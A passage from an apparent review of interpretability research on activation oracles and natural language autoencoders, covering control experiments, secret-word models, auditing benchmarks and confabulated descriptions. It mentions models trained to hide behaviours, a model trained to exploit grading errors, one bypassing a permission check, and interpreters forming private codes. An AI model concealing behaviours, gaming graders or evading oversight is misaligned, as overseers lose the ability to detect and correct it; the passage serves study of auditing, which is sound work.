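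They also fine-tuned a subject with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The next table gives the average probability of each word when this subject was giving hints.

| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| the leaf subject | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| the moon subject | 0.069 | 0.143 |

All three oracles received the same activations, so the blind spot must come from the oracle's training.

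A user could not tell this from the leaf oracle's confidence. When asked about the leaf subject's hints, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the 0.80 given by the oracle trained on the original model. But it gave "leaf" an average probability of only 0.28, compared with 0.63 from the other oracle.

### Why a constant fact disappears

The likely cause is that all the training answers omit the same thing. Each activation from the leaf subject can be written as t + c, where t depends on the text and c is a trace of "leaf" that fine-tuning has added to every activation. The training answers come from the text, so they depend on t and not on c.

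Suppose c leads the oracle to give "leaf" a probability of 0.2 when the right answer is another word. The probabilities of all other words then shrink by a fifth, and the loss on the right word rises by −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. This penalty recurs throughout the training data, so the oracle learns to ignore c. An oracle trained on the original model doesn't incur this penalty, because the direction for "leaf" appears mainly when the text is about leaves, and the answers then mention leaves too.

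Bersia and Gaintseva did not test this explanation directly, but some of their measurements fit it. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed the willing subjects' average activation on unrelated prompts, and ranked tokens by how much that change favoured them. After training on the game alone, "moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th, "leaf" 734th and "flag" 3,770th. When half the training data was ordinary chat, none of the five words ranked in the top 20,000, and the blind spot was much smaller. "Book" doesn't fit the explanation, because the book oracle was unusually bad at finding it even though it ranked only about 47,000th after training on the game alone.

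If the training answers never mention a secret, the oracle would learn to leave it out, even if every answer is correct. Filtering the labels for accuracy would not prevent this. Training on many subjects with different secrets would not prevent it either, because the oracle would learn to ignore all of them. The answers would have to name some of the secrets, with others held out for testing.

The same problem could affect a trait that the original model already had, such as a habit from its chat training. The trait would be present in most of the activations that an oracle trained on that model receives, but the oracle might never mention it. This is a prediction, because Bersia and Gaintseva studied only planted words in one 8-billion-parameter model.

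Newer training data may reduce the risk for some habits. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains the oracle to predict the subject's own reply or its next step of reasoning in a quarter of the examples. Unlike answers taken from web pages, the answers in these examples can reflect how the subject behaves. They would not help with a word that the subject never writes.

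### Auditing benchmarks and synthetic functions

In the guessing game, the experimenter knows there is a secret word and asks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a real audit. It includes 56 language models that have various hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. An investigating agent tries to find each behaviour with a configurable set of tools.

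Some tools that did well when tested on their own did not make the agent more successful. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies, especially those that used other language models to generate varied prompts. An interpreter that can name a secret when asked may therefore be of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask.

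Other benchmarks start from a function whose behaviour is known exactly. In FIND, which Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues published in 2023, an automated interpreter tries inputs on a black box, such as a numerical formula or a rule for changing text, and describes what the box does. The researchers compared these descriptions with the functions and found that language models tended to describe a function's overall behaviour and miss local exceptions, much as automatic labels tend to be too broad. But a formula has no activations, so FIND is better suited to testing agents that run experiments than interpreters that read vectors.

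### How far planted facts resemble learned ones

A planted fact can be unusually easy to find because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces throughout a model's activations, as Bersia and Gaintseva found using unrelated prompts. Researchers try to limit these traces by mixing in ordinary data. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, chat made up 90 percent of the fine-tuning data for the secret words and the gender task, and half of it for the models that gave bad advice. When Bersia and Gaintseva's willing subjects were trained on the game alone, the oracle trained on the original model recovered 94 percent of words from hints. It recovered 78 percent when half of the subjects' training data was chat.

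A planted fact can also be unusually hard to find, as the invented biographies suggest. A model that learns a fact from thousands of varied documents could probably also use it to answer a yes-or-no question. The method of planting also mattered in *AuditBench*, where hidden behaviours were easier to find when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and harder to find when models had been trained more thoroughly against confessing. An interpreter's score on one kind of planted fact therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on facts that a model learned in ordinary training.

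Testing on naturally learned facts creates a different problem, because the interpreter may have learned them too. Researchers tried to extract information about politically sensitive events in China that Qwen models have learned but avoid giving. The interpreter, also a fine-tuned Qwen model, sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. A correct answer about such facts is therefore no evidence that the interpreter read anything from the activations. A planted secret avoids this problem because the experimenter can keep it out of the interpreter's training data.

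A third option is to ask about something the subject model is doing at that moment and check the interpreter's reply by experiment. The benchmark in *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes questions about which answer the subject would give if its reasoning were interrupted, which researchers can check by interrupting it. They don't have to plant a fact, and the interpreter can't have memorised the answer. But the reasoning so far may already make the answer obvious to anyone who reads it.

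## Checking that a description comes from the activation

An interpreter can give a correct answer without getting it from the activation. If the subject model reads "the United States" and the interpreter answers "the dollar" when asked for the country's currency, the activations may contain only the country's name. As in the Mount Everest example, the interpreter may have added the currency from its own general knowledge. It may also have guessed from the question alone. The adapters that wrote fluent descriptions of a vector of zeros show how easily an interpreter falls back on what its training descriptions usually look like.

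An accuracy score can't separate these possibilities, even if the right answers don't depend on any labels. Researchers have to change the interpreter's input and see whether its answers change.

### Four controls

The simplest control is a text-only baseline, in which a language model answers the same questions from the subject model's text, without the activations. Suppose an interpreter answers 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly and the baseline answers 78 percent. The interpreter's score is then poor evidence of insight into the subject model, because reading the text alone gives almost the same score. The activations could improve on the baseline only for the 220 questions it missed, and the interpreter's net gain of 20 questions is 9 percent of that number.

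A gain of a given size is more likely to be luck when the interpreter and the baseline get different questions right. If the interpreter got 40 questions right that the baseline missed, and missed 20 that the baseline got right, the difference is 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6 standard errors. If the two numbers were 200 and 180, the difference would be 20 / √380 ≈ 1.0 standard error, which could easily be chance.

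The gap can be small even when the interpreter uses the activations, since it may recover the text from them. To check whether it uses them, researchers give it activations from a different prompt. If its accuracy on the original questions falls from 80 to 45 percent, the right activations added 35 points, and the remaining 45 percent came from the questions and general knowledge.

The substitute activations must come from an unrelated text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a probe on the activations from the next row of a dataset, and it scored 0.163, which was above chance. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts. When the substitutes came from rows half the dataset away, the score fell to chance.

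A third control replaces the subject model with a randomly initialised one, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Its activations still carry traces of the input words. The researcher trains a new interpreter on these activations, because the original one couldn't read them. If the new interpreter scores 70 percent, an interpreter can get most of the original score using only traces of the words and its own knowledge of the world.

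| Input (invented example) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the subject model's activations | 80% |
| the text alone | 78% |
| activations of a randomly initialised model, with a new interpreter | 70% |
| activations from another prompt | 45% |

An interpreter with these results does use the activations, but mostly as a copy of the text.

The last control is to ask about facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as secret words that researchers train into a model by fine-tuning. The text-only baseline then drops to chance. If the interpreter couldn't have learned the fact anywhere else, a right answer must come from the activations.

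### Questions the text can answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied several of these controls to existing interpreters in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained an explainer on feature labels.) They use "privileged information" to mean facts that can be learned from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

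They started with six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, that earlier work had used to test interpreters. They tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question. The table shows average accuracy when each model interpreted its own activations.

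| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither method beat the text baseline on average, although LIT did better on some topics. With Llama, LIT identified athletes' sports 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the baseline. Part of that lead may come from LIT giving shorter answers, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens and the baseline tended to write long replies.

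The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from layer 15 activations, and gave only the reconstructed prompt to an ordinary Llama. This Llama averaged 64 percent on the six topics, compared with 61 percent for LIT using the same layer. The words recoverable from the activations were therefore enough to explain LIT's score, though LIT may not work by recovering them.

When Ministral learned to read Llama's activations, using one layer, its average accuracy was only about 8 percent. Its text-only score shows that it had the general knowledge to answer many of the questions, but it apparently couldn't recover from Llama's activations what the questions were about.

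To test facts that the text doesn't reveal, the researchers fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people, then asked interpreters about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes were typical for the person's name, and LIT answered 33 percent of the questions correctly on average. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to under 4 percent. In a third, the attributes were made up as well, and LIT answered no questions correctly. When LIT was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones. It was giving the attributes a name suggests instead of those the subject model had learned.

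In the most revealing test, the researchers reversed the usual arrangement and taught the made-up facts to the interpreter but not to the subject model. An interpreter that only reported the subject model's knowledge would have scored zero. LIT averaged 27 percent, compared with 24 percent on held-out people when both models had learned such facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of both scores. Even so, the result gives no sign that LIT needed the subject model to know the answer.

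These experiments cover only two methods, one trained and one untrained, on models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that interpreters never read learned facts. Activation Oracles have named planted secret words and done slightly better on shuffled biographies. A linear probe in the made-up world also averaged only about 25 percent, so the activations may not have represented the facts clearly. The study more strongly supports the conclusion that a high benchmark score is no evidence of privileged information when the questions can be answered from the text.

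### Predicting the effect of an edit

An interpreter could be useful if it helped people predict what the subject model would do, even if it revealed no hidden facts. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether interpreters help in this way, using a procedure called CHIVE. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

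In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The tool was an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse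 autoencoder with labelled features.

None of the tools helped. The team measured how often a true claim got a higher probability than a false one. Across the settings it tried, the tools changed this rate by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every margin of error included zero. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the subject and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change the result either. The team included developers of Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders, which makes it less likely that it used the tools badly.

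The descriptions may still have been true. For the randomNum mistake, the autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor find the cause. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript normally showed both already. The predictor needed to know how the two were connected. A language model found that the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

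An accurate description could fail this test because the activation may not contain the connection, or because the transcript already makes it obvious. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The null result still limits how much the tools could be adding to a transcript, at least for everyday behaviour. Models with planted habits are different, because the descriptions can show the habit as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt.

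The result also matters for claims about a model's motives. In a post about *Would this change your answer?*, the team considers the claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a prediction about behaviour. The team recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

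The team also checked whether interpreters are needed to come up with explanations. For four cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested why a Claude model behaved oddly, they gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the cause, and their wording may have made it easier to guess.

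### Training an interpreter by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders need no labels for features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from two copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It receives z but not h, and outputs an estimate ĥ. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, and training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

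The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from descriptions to activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement because it produces words, so the error doesn't change smoothly with its parameters. For the open models, the researchers sample several descriptions of each activation, reward each one with −‖h − ĥ‖², and make the better ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the initial verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

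They report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for an average over all activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first phase, in which the models learn from summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. A score of 0.75 means that the squared error is a quarter of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

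Dingeto ran a kind of text-only baseline on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using the cosine similarity between h and ĥ:

r = (similarity − similarity to mismatched activations) / (1 − similarity to mismatched activations).

The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84, while the original text scored 0.27. Part of the gap exists because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions rather than ordinary text, but Dingeto judges that most of it comes from information in the descriptions.

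Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked a language model to answer questions from the descriptions. Its accuracy rose during training, from 83 to 86 percent on one set of classification questions about Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests. The scores can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that its descriptions contain more than could be inferred from the text.

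The researchers' interventions are better evidence. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the subject model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. So the description had identified a plan that affected the output, but this doesn't confirm the rest of the description.

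One auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the systems that grade its answers. Agents with an autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data. But the autoencoder started from a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the documents about those errors. As in the reversed test with made-up facts, the idea might have come from the verbaliser rather than the activations. Giving the verbaliser activations from the unaltered Haiku would show whether it mentioned the grading errors anyway.

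*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this concern by applying autoencoders to fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained for. The results on four models suggest that the descriptions can reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning. The autoencoders were better at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned than a method that didn't look inside the model, but worse than the best tools for comparing two models.

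### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders' descriptions contain fabricated details. Descriptions of activations from the couplet included an introductory sentence that wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

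*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic released. One judge answered questions from the description alone. Another split the description into separate claims and checked each against the text.

| Subject model | Classification questions right | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
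|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The same descriptions were useful for answering questions, even though most of their individual claims were unsupported. The last column probably overstates the errors, because the judge saw only the text up to the activation. If a description correctly mentioned the subject model's plan to write "rabbit", the judge would count that claim as unsupported. But many of the claims are clearly wrong. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names.

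When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for Claude. The models and judges differed, so both results may be right, but neither is evidence that longer training makes the descriptions more truthful.

Lek and colleagues also used a stricter substitution control. They replaced a text's description with that of a closely related text that has a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". After a few hundred training updates, the judge typically assigned the right answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the matching description as with the substitute. Some of this difference is because the substitute points to a wrong answer, but the descriptions must still contain some details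 specific to their text, as well as its topic.

### Gist and private codes

To see why reconstruction tolerates false details, suppose the first number in an activation represents rivers, the second the Rhine and the third the Nile. The subject model reads about the Rhine, and its activation is (0.96, 0.28, 0).

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "the Rhine" | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0 |
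| "a river" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.08 |
| "the Nile" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.16 |
| "a violin" | a vector at right angles to the activation | 2 |

The false description gets most of the reward because the topic makes up most of the activation. If the activation didn't encode which river the text was about, the reconstructor would learn to ignore the name, and the first three descriptions would score the same.

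Dingeto tested for this in the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered r by more than 0.05, while 4.2 percent lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6 percent by more than 0.10. The edits had to leave the surrounding text unchanged. An earlier editing model often rewrote that text too, which made reconstruction seem to depend on about seven times as many claims.

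Dingeto calls the 2 percent a lower bound on the share of claims that reconstruction depends on, which is different from the share that are true. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the main test missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 8 percent, which is still small. Other changes to the descriptions also show that the reconstructor was using their general meaning. Paraphrasing lowered r only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04.

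Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on template-based stories whose facts were all known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" made reconstruction worse, so these false words carried information. The verbaliser and reconstructor had learned a private code, in which words could stand for something other than their usual meanings. This happened in all five runs with standard training.

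A second reconstructor, trained without the verbaliser's descriptions, revealed the codes. For the facts involved, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims that had affected reconstruction before still did.

Nobody has shown hidden codes in the descriptions from a released autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, and they took this as evidence against hidden messages. That rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but a code could also depend on the things a description mentions, such as a market or a mirror, and these would survive translation. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code. In the team's early runs without the summaries, some autoencoders did begin producing garbled text while reconstruction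 improved.

### What replaces label error

Training by reconstruction doesn't fully remove the influence of written examples. The summaries used in the first phase are automatic labels for whole texts, and they can include details that the activation has lost. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner first trained one autoencoder on examples with implausible claims and another on normal examples. After reconstruction training, the two had nearly the same reconstruction score (0.68 and 0.70), but a judge found 0.7 percent of the first one's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent of the second's.

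The main limit on such an interpreter is that a text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Averaging can reduce label errors if they are random, but there is no similar reason for false details to disappear from these descriptions, because training penalises them only if they make reconstruction worse.

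The objective can also fail to reward true information. If h and the guess u both have length 1, then ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u. Let μ be the average of the activations that fit a description. The best guess has an expected error of 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on the length of μ. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the average is zero with or without it, so the error stays at 2. They changed the training so that the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from an activation, which rewards such information. This kept most of the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

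Some facts are not in the activation, so a better interpreter can't recover them. In Dingeto's tests on Qwen, probes recovered specific facts from single positions only about 6 percent of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18 percent for the gist. Choosing among several descriptions helped the adapters trained on feature labels, but it made little difference in these tests. Even when a judge with access to the truth picked the best of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent.

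*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims through several changes, including using activations from multiple layers and positions. All of its auditing tests improved early in training, but some got worse when training went on too long. Someone training an autoencoder therefore needs known facts to decide when to stop, just as someone training on faulty labels does.
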